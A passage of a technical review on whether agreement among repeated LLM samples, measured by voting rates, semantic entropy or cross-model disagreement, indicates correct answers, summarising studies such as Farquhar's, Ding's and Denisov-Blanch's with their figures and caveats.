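Majority voting produces an answer and an agreement rate, which is the share of samples that give the most common answer. Many systems treat this rate as a confidence score. If 48 of 50 samples agree, the software shows the answer to the user. If only 20 agree, it declines to answer, draws more samples, or passes the question to a larger model or a person. The score is popular because it can be computed without an answer key or access to the model's internals.

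High agreement between samples is good evidence that further samples would give the same answer. How often that answer is right depends on the model and the questions, so researchers have had to measure it.

### Semantic entropy

It is hard to count how many free-text answers agree, because they can state the same fact in different words. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) proposed a score that measures how much the samples differ in meaning, regardless of wording. Computing this score takes three steps.

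1. The model answers the same question several times. Farquhar and colleagues used ten samples at a temperature of 1.
2. A language model compares the answers and judges whether each implies the other, given the question. If the implication holds in both directions, the two answers go into the same group. "Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" imply each other when the question asks for the capital of France.
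3. The software computes the entropy of the groups. If group c holds a share p_c of the samples, the entropy is H = −Σ p_c ln p_c.

The standard version weights each answer by the probability the model gave its words. Counting the answers in each group works about as well and needs only the text.

One of the paper's examples is a question about the target of sotorasib, a cancer drug. The model sometimes answers KRAS G12C, which is correct, and sometimes KRAS G12D. If seven of ten samples are G12C and three are G12D, the entropy is −(0.7 ln 0.7 + 0.3 ln 0.3), or about 0.61.

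| Sizes of the groups | Agreement rate | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100% | 0 |
| 7, 3 | 70% | 0.61 |
| 7, 1, 1, 1 | 70% | 0.94 |
| ten groups of 1 | 10% | 2.30 |

Entropy uses slightly more information than the agreement rate because it also depends on how the minority answers are split. But neither score depends on which answer is correct. If all ten samples gave the wrong answer, G12D, the entropy would be 0, the same as if all ten were right.

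The grouping step can also go wrong. Asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, a model answered "1998" in some samples and "1 October 1998" in others. The method put these in different groups and flagged a correct answer as doubtful.

Researchers usually grade such scores by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen correct one. Random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Across 30 combinations of tasks and models, semantic entropy averaged 0.79, compared with 0.69 for entropy computed on the exact wording and 0.70 for asking the model whether its answer was true.

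Farquhar and colleagues targeted "confabulations", by which they mean wrong answers that change with the random seed. They state that the method doesn't help with errors the model has learned consistently, for example from misconceptions in its training data. Their test set included both kinds of error, and they took the good result as a sign that a large share of those models' errors were arbitrary.

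Semantic entropy can be applied to a long answer by splitting the text into separate claims, writing questions that each claim would answer, and computing the entropy of fresh answers to those questions. This worked on 150 claims from biographies written by GPT-4. But Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, found that in long texts from four Qwen3 models of up to 8 billion parameters, semantic entropy was about 30% lower on later claims in a run of unsupported claims than on the first. Chakrabarti argues that the first invention becomes a premise for the text after it, so the model's uncertainty falls back to normal while the error remains.

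### An audit with 265,000 samples

Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, tested the agreement rate on harder material, using coursework from a graduate computer science class. Each of 53 participants compared two setups on questions from GPQA Diamond and from the AIME, an American mathematics competition with whole-number answers from 0 to 999. Some compared OpenAI's GPT-4.1-nano with the larger GPT-4.1-mini, and others compared mini with the full GPT-4.1. The rest used only mini and compared a plain prompt with one that asked for step-by-step reasoning. Participants drew 50 samples for every question and setup at a temperature of 1, which produced 5,300 sets of 50 samples, or 265,000 samples in total.

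Ding then computed the rank correlation between the agreement rate and whether the majority answer was correct (0 means no relationship). The correlation was positive for all twelve combinations of setup and benchmark, ranging from 0.20 to 0.38 on GPQA and from 0.31 to 0.59 on the AIME. The lowest and highest values correspond roughly to AUROCs of 0.6 and 0.86. Agreement therefore carries information about correctness, but very little in some settings.

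Some of the weakness on GPQA is unavoidable, because a four-option test rewards guessing and a lucky guess looks just like an unlucky one. Althoubi works out how much this matters for a model that either knows an answer or guesses. If its accuracy is a and the chance of a lucky guess is c, it knows a share K = (a − c)/(1 − c) of the answers, and no score based on its own output can have an AUROC above

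K/a + ½(1 − K)c/a.

GPT-4.1's majority answer was right on 48% of the GPQA entries, which gives a ceiling of about 0.82. Its actual correlation of 0.20 corresponds to roughly 0.6, so guessing explains only part of the shortfall.

The problem is clearest when the entries are split into those with at least 80% agreement and those with less. The last column below is calculated from Ding's other figures.

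| Setup on GPQA Diamond | Entries with at least 80% agreement | Majority wrong on these | Majority wrong on the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-nano | 50% | 50% | about 70% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 62% | 36% | about 68% |
| GPT-4.1-mini, step-by-step prompt | 59% | 28% | about 62% |
| GPT-4.1 | 77% | 48% | about 65% |

GPT-4.1-mini's high-agreement entries had about half the error rate of its other entries. GPT-4.1's samples agreed more often but were no more accurate, so high agreement was weaker evidence that an answer was correct. With an 80% agreement threshold, a system would accept about three quarters of GPT-4.1's answers, and nearly half of those would be wrong.

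The 48% figure needs some care because the runners tested GPT-4.1 only with plain prompts, which they wrote themselves. If a model replies with just a letter, fifty samples do little more than measure that letter's probability, since there is no reasoning in which the runs could diverge. The step-by-step prompt gave mini the lowest error rate in the table, and it might have helped GPT-4.1 too. The runners also didn't record the exact model versions, so Ding repeated the comparison on 48 questions, using known versions and 20 samples per question. GPT-4.1 and mini each got 48% of the questions right, but average agreement was 89% for GPT-4.1 and 82% for mini.

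On 50 GPQA questions, agreement between samples correlated with correctness more strongly than two other confidence measures did, though with so few questions the differences could be chance. The correlation was 0.31 for agreement, 0.21 for the confidence Mini stated on a scale of 0 to 100, and 0.19 for the probability Mini gave that its own answer was true.

The probability of the final letter in a single run doesn't replace repeated sampling either. Bahuguna looked at samples from Qwen2.5-7B whose answers differed from the majority answer to the same question. In the median case, the model gave the letter it wrote at least 700 million times the probability of the next-best option. Its reasoning had already determined the answer by the time it reached the final letter, and only another run could have shown that it might reach a different one.

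### The same wrong answer for every runner

Several runners often worked on the same question, so Ding could check whether errors with high agreement recurred across runners. A question counted as "confidently wrong" for a runner if at least 80% of the samples agreed and at most 30% were correct. For GPT-4.1 on GPQA, 28% of the questions were confidently wrong for every runner who tried them, and 50% for at least one. The runners used different prompts, so the wording of a single prompt can't explain all of the repeated errors. But a question had only about 2.5 runners per setup on average, and participants may have shared code, so being confidently wrong for every runner is a weaker condition than it sounds.

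Some of these answers may have been wrongly counted as errors. Ding found that a minority of the GPQA questions looked ambiguous or had a doubtful answer key. In one case, the key listed B, while GPT-4.1 and three Claude models all answered D. When the key is wrong, a correct answer that a model gives consistently is counted as a confident error. This inflates the number of confident errors and makes agreement look less reliable, though Ding doesn't estimate by how much.

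Samples may also agree on a position in the list of options rather than on an answer. Ding took 48 GPQA questions, put the options into two new random orders, and drew 50 samples per question for each order. The majority chose the same content in every order on only 35% of the questions for mini and 56% for GPT-4.1. Both models also chose option D too rarely, about 15% of the time, regardless of its content.

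Accuracy also fell after shuffling, from 50% to 29% for mini and from 46% to 39% for GPT-4.1. This is harder to interpret because the correct answers were already spread evenly over the four letters, so a bias against D should have lowered accuracy about as much before shuffling as after it. The drops could be due to chance, since the uncertainty ranges overlap. The training data might also have included some questions in their original order.

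Ding's exploratory check on Anthropic's models used ten samples on each of 48 GPQA questions. Claude Opus 4.7 had the highest agreement. It reached 80% agreement on 88% of the questions and was wrong on 36% of those. The smaller Claude Sonnet 4.6 was wrong on only 20% of its high-agreement answers, and its correlation of 0.74 was higher than any in the main study. This resembles the GPT-4.1 pattern, but the two models' overall accuracy differed by only about two questions (58% for Opus and 63% for Sonnet). Ding also could not control the temperature, and these models reason internally even when prompted for a direct answer.

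### Deciding when to stop sampling

Agreement worked much better when Ding used it only to save computation. In a simulation on the stored samples, a rule that stopped sampling as soon as a consensus had formed used an average of 19.8 samples per question instead of 50, a saving of 60% with the same error rate. For mini with the step-by-step prompt, the saving was 82%.

This works because the rule, like Ota and colleagues' stopping rule, only has to find the model's most common answer, which may be wrong.

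Agreement was less successful as a way to decide which questions to send to a better model. Ding simulated a system that sent low-agreement questions from a cheaper model to a more expensive one. Its best accuracy on GPQA was 36%, barely above the 34% that random routing could reach and below the 40% from using mini for every question. Too many difficult questions ended up with GPT-4.1, which gave more consistent but not better answers.

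Bahuguna's results on two small models fit this division. A rule that accepted the majority answer from eight samples if at least 75% agreed, and otherwise took a majority vote over 64, came within 0.2 percentage points of the accuracy of always using 64. It used 63% as many samples for Qwen2.5-7B and 71% as many for Llama-3-8B. But agreement was a poor guide to correctness. On the questions with the highest agreement, Qwen's majority answer was right 52.5% of the time and Llama's 28.6%. Llama did worse on these questions than on its low-agreement ones, and Bahuguna found no explanation.

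### Models that reason at length

Ding's main study included no models trained to reason at length before answering, and these models now matter most. They are hard to compare with ordinary models because the two usually also differ in size and training. Althoubi avoided this problem by using Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B, which let users turn reasoning on or off without changing the weights. Each model answered every problem in five benchmarks eight times in each mode.

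To measure how concentrated the errors were, Althoubi computed the chance that two wrong samples on the same problem give the same wrong answer. If n samples are wrong and n_a of them give answer a, this is

Σ n_a(n_a − 1) / (n(n − 1)).

With four wrong samples, three of which match, the value is 0.5. Switching reasoning on raised the average in all ten combinations of model size and benchmark. For the 8B model, the average rose from 0.38 to 0.51 on MATH-500 and from 0.65 to 0.77 on GPQA Diamond. Looking only at problems on which both modes made errors, the increase also appeared in all nine combinations that had enough of them, so it wasn't just a result of the reasoning mode failing on harder problems.

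This made agreement a slightly worse confidence score, as one would expect. On MATH-500, its AUROC fell from 0.952 to 0.918 for the 8B model and from 0.956 to 0.939 for the 32B model. On the other four benchmarks together, it fell from 0.869 to 0.805 and from 0.893 to 0.830, respectively. The evidence for a decline is modest, since agreement was a better score without reasoning on only three of the five benchmarks individually. Reasoning also reduced the average share of problems on which most samples were wrong from 37% to 14%.

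These AUROCs are much higher than Ding's results suggest, probably in large part because of the choice of questions. MATH-500 has open-ended answers, and the models get most of them right. On GPQA Diamond, agreement scored between 0.74 and 0.80 for Althoubi's four reasoning models. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) also reports that agreement tracked accuracy over 36 combinations of models and datasets, but warns that it "is not a correctness probability". Its method trains a confidence score that takes less compute to predict agreement, without using correct answers. Such a score will also be high for wrong answers that the model gives consistently.

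Althoubi tried to improve on agreement by combining it with five other signals, including the length of the reply and the probabilities of its words. The combination looked better than agreement alone on the benchmark used to fit it, but the average gain on the other four benchmarks was zero. Some signals also changed direction between settings. In the 8B model, a high probability for the final answer counted towards correctness with reasoning off and against it with reasoning on.

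### Consistently wrong answers

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, studied errors that agreement between samples cannot reveal. They took the answer a model gives when it always picks the most likely next word. If that answer was wrong, they sampled 15 more answers at a temperature of 0.5. They called the error consistent if all 15 had the same meaning as the original answer, and inconsistent otherwise.

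This test is strict, and its result depends on the settings. A wrong answer with a 90% chance on each draw would appear in all 15 draws only 21% of the time, so many nearly unanimous errors count as inconsistent. At a higher temperature, fewer errors would be unanimous.

Tan and colleagues counted consistent and inconsistent errors on science and trivia questions in nine Qwen and Llama models with 1 billion to 72 billion parameters. Larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors, but the number of consistent errors stayed about the same or rose slightly, so consistent errors made up a growing share of the total. The study doesn't establish why. Larger models may repeat misconceptions that are common in their training data, or they may vary their answers less in general, which would turn some inconsistent errors into consistent ones. All nine models are from 2024, and the trend may not hold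 for today's models.

The paper also tests how well several detectors separate errors from correct answers. The table gives the range of AUROCs over four models and two datasets.

| Detector | Inconsistent errors | Consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.82–0.92 | 0.36–0.54 |
| Average probability of the words | 0.65–0.86 | 0.46–0.63 |
| Asking the model whether its answer is true | 0.67–0.85 | 0.53–0.75 |
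| Probe of internal states, trained on the same dataset | 0.86–0.96 | 0.75–0.86 |
| Probe of internal states, trained on the other dataset | 0.86–0.92 | 0.69–0.79 |

The collapse of semantic entropy on consistent errors follows from their definition. Tan and colleagues selected these errors because the samples did not disagree, so their entropy is at or near zero, the minimum. If every consistent error and 90% of correct answers have zero entropy, a random pair of one error and one correct answer ties 90% of the time, and each tie counts as half a success. In the other 10%, the correct answer has the higher entropy, which counts as a failure. The AUROC is then 0.45, about what the experiment found. The few results slightly above 0.5 presumably come from fresh samples or small differences in grouping. The same selection makes entropy look better on inconsistent errors, because it removes the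 cases that entropy would miss.

The probe results are more informative. A probe is a small classifier trained on labelled examples to predict whether an answer is wrong from the network's internal states, the numbers it computes as it processes the answer. A probe doesn't compare samples, so the definition of consistent errors doesn't guarantee that it will do worse on them. It still did worse in every comparison. The internal states for these errors apparently resemble those for correct answers more than the states for other errors do. Tan and colleagues conclude that the model's own states may not be enough to detect consistent errors. But scores of 0.75 to 0.86 are well above chance, so the states still contain a useful signal for someone who has labelled examples and access to the network.

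### Asking a second model

Drawing more samples from a model can't expose an error it makes consistently, but a different model may not make the same error. Tan and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions that Qwen2.5-14B consistently got wrong. This is one pair of models, and the Llama model is five times as large, so it may know more of the answers. Overlap can be much greater on multiple-choice questions. In Ding's check, GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose the same wrong option on 10 of the 14 GPQA questions that they both missed.

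Tan and colleagues built a detector that combines the scores of two probes. One is trained on the internal states of the model that gave the answer, and the other on those of a second model that is fed the same answer. On consistent errors, the combined score reached an AUROC of 0.81 to 0.93, compared with 0.75 to 0.86 for the original model's probe alone.

Part of that improvement comes from using a stronger model rather than from combining two models. For answers from Qwen2.5-7B, the best combination with Qwen2.5-72B gave no weight to the smaller model's probe. The result with the small Llama-3.2-3B is better evidence that adding a different model helps. Its probe alone scored 0.813, slightly below the original model's 0.825, but the two together scored 0.845.

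A user without access to internal states can compare the answers themselves. Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues (2026), in *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification*, did this with five models of 7 to 9 billion parameters from different developers. A separate program rated the similarity in meaning of any two answers. The authors, most of them at MIT or a joint MIT and IBM laboratory, then computed three quantities:

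- Self-disagreement is 1 minus the average similarity between samples from the model under test.
- Total uncertainty is 1 minus the average similarity between that model's samples and samples from the whole group.
- Cross-model disagreement is total uncertainty minus self-disagreement.

Suppose a model gives the same wrong answer every time, and that answer has an average similarity of only 0.3 to the group's answers. The model's self-disagreement is 0, but the total uncertainty is 0.7, so the answer is flagged.

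Hamidieh and colleagues kept the number of samples equal at ten, taking either all ten from one model or two from each of the five. Averaged over the models, total uncertainty had a higher AUROC than self-disagreement on all ten tasks. The largest gain was 0.15, on questions that require combining facts from several documents. Among the 5% of answers with the least self-disagreement, cross-model disagreement was still clearly higher for wrong answers than for correct ones, so it can help detect consistent errors.

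The gains were smaller for the two commercial models in the study, both of which are now old. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, the AUROC rose from 0.59 to 0.70 for GPT-4o and from 0.53 to 0.58 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which is still only slightly better than chance (0.5).

The models in the group have to differ in the right way. Hamidieh told MIT News, in *A better method for identifying overconfident large language models*, that choosing models from different companies had worked better than more complex approaches. Even then, disagreement is a poor sign of error when a question has many good answers. Two accurate summaries of a news story can differ a lot, and cross-model disagreement worked worst on summarization. It worked best on translation and on questions about a given text, where the models usually agreed when they were right.

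Comparing models can't reveal a mistake they all make. Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026), in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, studied this limit for next-word prediction. They divided the models' avoidable error into a part that shows up as disagreement and a part that all the models share. Both parts shrank as models grew, but the shared part shrank faster, so disagreement revealed a larger fraction of the error in larger models. Models that split from a common ancestor late in training disagreed much less than models trained separately from the start, so comparing several fine-tuned versions of one model is likely to be a poor way to detect errors.

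## Polling a model on questions with no checker

No test suite or proof checker can settle a forecast about next year or a disputed point of history. Some researchers hope that agreement can replace a checker. *Collective Reasoning Among LLMs* (2025), for example, proposes looking for a consensus among several models when nobody knows the true answer. *Consensus is Not Verification* (Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues, 2026) tested this idea with five ways of counting votes and concluded that polling does not make models more truthful. The results reveal errors that many models share, but parts of the experiment could hardly have come out differently.

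### Five models and 335 questions

The experiment used five open-weight models, meaning that anyone can download them: Google's Gemma-3-4B, OpenAI's GPT-oss-20B and GPT-oss-120B, and Alibaba's Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-235B. The numbers before the "B" give their sizes in billions of parameters. Every question had two possible answers, and the questions came from four sets:

- Com2Sense: 100 statements that test common sense.
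- BoolQ: 100 factual questions from a reading-comprehension set. The models saw only the question, without a passage to read.
- Humanity's Last Exam: 35 expert questions with yes-or-no answers.
- Predict-the-Future: 100 questions about events that happened after the models' training data ended.

Denisov-Blanch and colleagues knew the correct answers and used them for scoring, but the voting rules had no access to them. For each type of prompt, they drew 25 samples per question from each model at a temperature of 0.7 and another 25 at 1.0. One prompt asked for just YES or NO. Others asked for an answer with a confidence from 0 to 100, or for the percentage of language models that would answer yes. The researchers then applied five rules, both to each model's own samples and to a pool of 125 votes from all five models:

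1. Majority voting keeps the more common answer.
2. The highest-confidence rule keeps the answer that came with the highest stated confidence.
3. Confidence-weighted voting adds up the confidence behind each answer, so two votes at 95 beat three votes at 60.
4. Prediction-weighted voting gives more weight to answers that the model expects to be popular.
5. The "surprisingly popular" rule keeps the answer that gets more votes than the voters predicted.

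### How an answer can be surprisingly popular

Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017), in *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, devised the last rule for questions that most people get wrong. Most people say yes when asked whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, but the capital is Harrisburg. In a worked example from Denisov-Blanch and colleagues, 80% of respondents say yes and expect 95% of people to agree. The other 20% know the capital but also know that the mistake is common, so they expect 80% to say yes. The average prediction is 0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 80% = 92%. Only 80% actually say yes, so the rule picks "no" because it got 20% of the votes, more than the predicted 8%.

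The rule can correct the majority only if a minority knows the answer and foresees the majority's mistake. If nobody knows the answer and everyone says "yes", the 100% vote for "yes" exceeds any lower predicted share, so the rule picks "yes". It therefore can't overturn a unanimous vote. This is a serious limitation for samples from one model, which are often unanimous.

Stated confidence can't replace the predictions, even when everyone reasons perfectly. Prelec and colleagues show this by comparing the Philadelphia question with a similar one about Columbia, which really is the capital of South Carolina. In their idealized model, people know how the votes would split if "yes" were true and if "no" were true, but they don't know which answer is true. Each person has one private clue and updates on it by Bayes' rule.

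| | Philadelphia | Columbia |
|---|---|---|
| Share who vote yes | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| Confidence of yes voters | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| Confidence of no voters | 5/6 | 5/6 |
| Share of yes votes that yes voters predict | 6/7 | 1/2 |
| Share of yes votes that no voters predict | 5/7 | 1/4 |
| Correct answer | No | Yes |

The votes and confidences are identical, so any rule that uses only them must give the same answer to both questions and get one wrong. The predictions distinguish the two questions, because the actual share of yes votes is lower than either group predicted for Philadelphia and higher than either predicted for Columbia.

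In Prelec and colleagues' studies of people, the surprisingly popular rule made 21.3% fewer errors than majority voting over 490 items. The reduction was 48% on state capitals but only 14% on general knowledge. In one of the studies, voting also amplified a shared bias. When art professionals priced a work worth $100,000, each had about a 30% chance of placing it above $30,000, but the majority of the panel did so only 10% of the time. Most of them knew that expensive works are rare, and the vote counted this shared knowledge once for every person.

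### What the votes changed

The table averages the published results across models at a temperature of 1.0. Each model's votes come only from its own samples. The Com2Sense average covers four models because the published results for that dataset omit Gemma.

| Question set | Single sample | Majority | Highest confidence | Confidence-weighted | Prediction-weighted | Surprisingly popular |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
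| Expert questions | 20% | 19% | 16% | 16% | 19% | 19% |
| BoolQ | 72% | 74% | 72% | 74% | 72% | 74% |
| Forecasts | 51% | 50% | 52% | 51% | 49% | 50% |
| Com2Sense | 64% | 46% | 48% | 46% | 44% | 50% |

No rule for combining samples reliably beat a single sample, but the question sets are too small to show that voting never helps. On BoolQ, GPT-oss-20B's accuracy rose from 74.0% with one sample to 79.9% with a majority vote, but the 95% interval for the vote runs from 72% to 88%.

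The intervals for single samples look much too narrow. On BoolQ they extend only about 1.3 points either way, which is what 5,000 independent answers would give. But there were only 100 questions, each answered many times, and Denisov-Blanch and colleagues warn against treating repeated answers to one question as independent evidence.

The large drop on Com2Sense is also suspicious. It comes from three of the four models, whose votes scored about 23 to 24 points below their single samples. GPT-oss-20B, for example, scored 62.5% with single samples and 38.9% with the vote. Both figures can be true only if, on the questions the vote got wrong, at least 38% of the samples were correct on average. Many of the majorities would then have been narrow and likely to change in a new batch. Yet on Com2Sense, the more common answer changed between the two temperatures in only 1.5% of cases. The interval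 widths also suggest that the single-sample averages for these three models are based on about twice as many responses as the fourth model's, so the averages and the votes may not describe the same data. Over the other 16 combinations of model and question set, majority voting changed accuracy by an average of 0.1 points.

Across all four sets, raising the temperature from 0.7 to 1.0 changed the more common answer in 2.9% of cases. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues infer from this that the extra randomness didn't make the samples independent. But a model with a clear preference will give the same majority answer in batch after batch, even when its individual samples vary a lot. When the answer is one word with no reasoning before it, a higher temperature can't change which answer is more likely.

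The prompts probably limited how much voting could help. Asking for just YES or NO discourages written reasoning, which could vary between samples, although GPT-oss and Qwen3 models can reason before their visible answer. Two-option questions make vote shares easy to measure, but they are in one respect the hardest setting for majority voting, because all wrong answers are the same and can't split the vote, although Denisov-Blanch and colleagues call them the most favourable setting for polling.

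### Expert questions that earlier models had failed

Flipping a coin would get half of the expert questions right. The five models averaged 20%, and Denisov-Blanch and colleagues report an accuracy of 5.7% (two of 35 questions), presumably for the pooled vote. They interpret this below-chance accuracy as a systematic attraction to wrong answers. The way the exam's questions were chosen explains much of it.

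Contributors to *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) had to try each question on leading models before submitting it. They tried text-only questions on six models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1, and questions with images on four. A multiple-choice question could pass if one model answered it correctly, to allow for lucky guesses, but an exact-match question passed only if every model got it wrong. The 35 yes-or-no items were exact-match questions, so every model gave the same wrong answer to each of them.

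Suppose contributors write 1,000 yes-or-no questions. Each model has a 75% chance of being right on half of them and a 25% chance on the other half, which are misleading in some way, so a model scores 50% on the full set. The questions are then screened to keep only those that six models all get wrong. The chance of that is 0.25⁶, or 0.02%, for an ordinary question and 0.75⁶, or 18%, for a misleading one. About 89 questions remain, almost all of them misleading. A seventh model with the same tendencies will score about 25% on them, and a majority vote over many of its samples will score close to zero.

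Phan and colleagues say that low scores on the exam are "partially by design". The result is still evidence of shared error. None of Denisov-Blanch and colleagues' five models had taken part in the screening, so if each model made its own unrelated mistakes, they should have done about as well on these questions as on any others. Instead, they leaned towards the answers that had fooled the earlier models. But we can't tell from these 35 questions how often a poll would go wrong on expert questions that weren't selected for being hard for models.

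Some of the answer keys may also be wrong. Reviewers didn't have to verify a solution if that would take more than five minutes, and a later audit estimated that experts disagreed with about 15% of the public questions or answers. *HLE-Verified* (2026) found that models scored 30 to 40 points higher on the faulty questions after they were corrected. A yes-or-no question with the wrong key passes the screening when all the models give the true answer, so the screening may have let in a disproportionate number of these. At a rate of 15%, though, only about five of the 35 questions would be affected, too few to explain the low scores.

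The selection also undermines a result about the surprisingly popular rule. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues tried reversing the rule's choice, as a diagnostic, and the reversed choice was right on 80% of the expert questions. They conclude that surprising popularity pointed away from the truth there. But on questions chosen because models fail them, reversing almost any rule will look good. If the 5.7% is the accuracy of the pooled majority vote, doing the opposite of the majority would have scored 94%. (An appendix to the paper states that the rule brought large gains on this set, which contradicts both the main text and the published figures.)

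### Forecasts without information

Denisov-Blanch and colleagues call the forecasts their clearest negative test, arguing that voting should succeed there if it can bring out hidden expertise. All the rules stayed near 50%, as did single samples, which ranged from 49% to 53% depending on the model.

The models had no search tools, and the events came after their training data. They might still have known something useful, such as how often governments meet their deadlines, but their single-sample scores show little sign of it. Voting can strengthen a tendency towards the right answer only if one exists. Prelec and colleagues note the same limit in their own rule, which selects the answer that best fits the respondents' evidence but can't supply evidence they lack. The experiment shows that polling can't replace missing information. Whether polling helps models that have read the news and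 whether averaging their probabilities works better than counting yes-or-no votes are separate questions.

### Why voting works in mathematics

For comparison, the researchers took 128 problems from each of two mathematics sets, MATH and AIME, and drew 200 samples per problem. The most common answer was wrong on 3.9% to 25.8% of the MATH problems and 3.9% to 75.8% of the AIME problems, depending on the model. On these problems, the most common wrong answer made up 65% to 87% of all wrong answers for MATH and 20% to 63% for AIME.

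These percentages show how much of the vote a correct answer needs. If the commonest wrong answer makes up a share c of the wrong samples, the correct answer wins when its own share p is larger than c(1 − p), or

p > c / (1 + c).

At c = 20%, the correct answer needs about 17% of the samples to win the vote, and at c = 87% it needs about 47%. The measured concentrations probably overstate how much wrong answers coincide in general, because they come only from problems where the vote picked a wrong answer, which is more likely when errors are concentrated. Some are also based on very few problems, for example five (3.9% of 128). The AIME results also show that scattered errors don't help much when the correct answer is rare.

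Different models also gave the same wrong answer on 53% of the MATH problems that several of them got wrong.

According to Denisov-Blanch and colleagues, aggregation succeeds in mathematics because checkers can filter out wrong answers, not because agreement is a sign of truth. This describes repeated attempts at software repair well, since a test suite accepts or rejects each one, but it doesn't describe majority voting. When Wang and colleagues used voting to raise code-davinci-002's accuracy on school mathematics problems from 60.1% to 78.0%, they used the answer key only to score the result. Voting worked because the wrong answers were spread over many different values. *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* (2026) puts the typical gain from such votes at 5% to 20% on benchmarks that include StrategyQA, a set of multi-step yes-or-no questions. Voting can therefore help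 even with two options and no checker, if the samples reason their way to an answer and are right more often than wrong on enough questions.

Denisov-Blanch and colleagues add that when models converge on the same wrong answer, a checker has no correct answer to find. This is true only if all the samples agree, because a checker can pick out a single correct sample among 200, even though a majority vote would reject it.

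Checkers can also accept wrong answers, and *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* points out that drawing more samples until one passes can't reduce that risk. Suppose 10% of a model's samples are correct and always pass, and the checker also accepts 5% of the wrong ones. For every 1,000 samples, 100 correct and 45 wrong ones pass, so an accepted answer is right only 69% of the time, however many samples are drawn.

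### Choosing a letter after a random string

To see whether models agree even when there is nothing to know, Denisov-Blanch and colleagues generated 10,000 strings of 32 random characters. After each string, the model had to choose A, B, C or D. They compared pairs of models using Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement that two models would reach by chance given how often each one uses each letter:

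κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

The highest reported correlation between two models is 0.35. If both models used the four letters equally often, a kappa of 0.35 would mean that they made the same choice on 51% of the strings, compared with 25% by chance. Several pairs had correlations clearly above zero, and the pattern was similar at temperatures of 0 and 1.

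For kappa to be positive, the models' choices must depend on the string in similar ways. A shared preference for one letter isn't enough. If two models both choose A 70% of the time and each of the other letters 10% of the time, they will agree on 52% of the strings by chance, and kappa will be 0. The models may, for example, pick a letter that appears in the string. The paper's example string contains three d's and no a, b or c, ignoring case. If every character in a standard keyboard set is equally likely, about 94% of such strings contain at least one of the four letters in upper or lower case. Nobody appears to have checked this explanation against the 10,000 strings, though doing so would be easy.

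The test is good evidence of shared habits, because a random string has no correct answer that the models could all know. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues attribute the agreement to inductive biases, the tendencies a network brings to whatever it learns, but the experiment can't separate those from habits the models learned from similar text, such as the many multiple-choice tests on the internet. It also can't rule out shared knowledge, true or false, as a cause of agreement on real questions. When five models make the same factual mistake, a common misconception in their training data is a more natural explanation than a habit of choosing certain letters. Both causes probably contribute, but the study doesn't measure how much each one does.

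### Better rules without a checker

Denisov-Blanch and colleagues also found that models predict how other models will vote much better than they judge whether an answer is correct. This is less surprising when the crowd consists largely of a model's own samples, since its own answer is already a good guide to the result. They suggest, but don't test, treating predicted consensus as a warning that a question needs checking. But most majority answers on BoolQ were correct, so a system that flagged every consensus would flag many correct answers.

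Their broadest claim is that no rule based only on agreement, confidence or predicted popularity can reliably make answers more truthful when errors are correlated. Correlation alone doesn't imply this, as the earlier example of a model with accuracies of 95% and 55% showed. The claim does hold for unanimous votes, because no rule can tell a wrong answer from a correct one when both come with the same votes, confidences and predictions.

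*Beyond Majority Voting* (Ai, Pan and colleagues, 2025) independently found that the surprisingly popular rule is a poor fit for language models. The study calculated the expected votes from how often models' answers coincide, rather than asking the models for predictions. In a simulation with two options and four voters who were right 60%, 70%, 80% and 90% of the time, the rule scored 79.9%, compared with 85.1% for majority voting. A modified rule scored 90.5% without using any correct answers, mostly by exploiting differences between the voters. With four real models on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, the modified rule scored 90.0%, compared with 89.3% for majority voting and 91.0% for the best single model.

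Samples from one model have no such differences to use. Ai and colleagues prove that majority voting is the best possible rule when voters are equally accurate and their votes are independent once the correct answer is fixed. Over a whole test, repeated samples aren't independent in this sense, because they also share the difficulty of each question. But they are equally accurate, so there is no reason to give one more weight than another.

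Votes from other models can add information that repeated samples lack. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) used agreement across models, without an outside checker, to select among twelve candidate answers from Qwen3-235B. This was more accurate than a vote over that model's own answers on all seven benchmarks, by 0.5 to 20 points. The benchmarks include the AIME, where wrong answers can take many different values, so the result doesn't directly apply to yes-or-no questions. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues allow for such exceptions in the more cautious summary of their paper's conference version, *Truthfulness Does Not Scale Like Reasoning*, where they write that polling "usually" fails to make answers more truthful when nobody can easily check them.

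## Repeated guesses by one person and by one model

Voting suits questions with a few possible answers. When the answer is a quantity, such as a date, price or probability, the natural way to combine samples is to average them. Psychologists tested averaging on people long before anyone tried it on language models. Averaging many people's guesses usually works because some people guess too high and others too low, an effect known as the wisdom of crowds. Two guesses from one person, or thirty answers from one model, have fewer opposite errors to cancel.

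### The crowd within

Vul and Pashler (2008), in *Measuring the Crowd Within*, asked people eight general-knowledge questions and then, without warning, asked for a second, different guess at each. Another group gave its second guesses three weeks later. The average of a person's two guesses was more accurate than a single guess. The benefit was larger after the delay, according to *Measuring the crowd within again* (2014). Vul and Pashler estimated that an immediate second guess helped about a tenth as much as a guess from another person, and a delayed one about a third as much.

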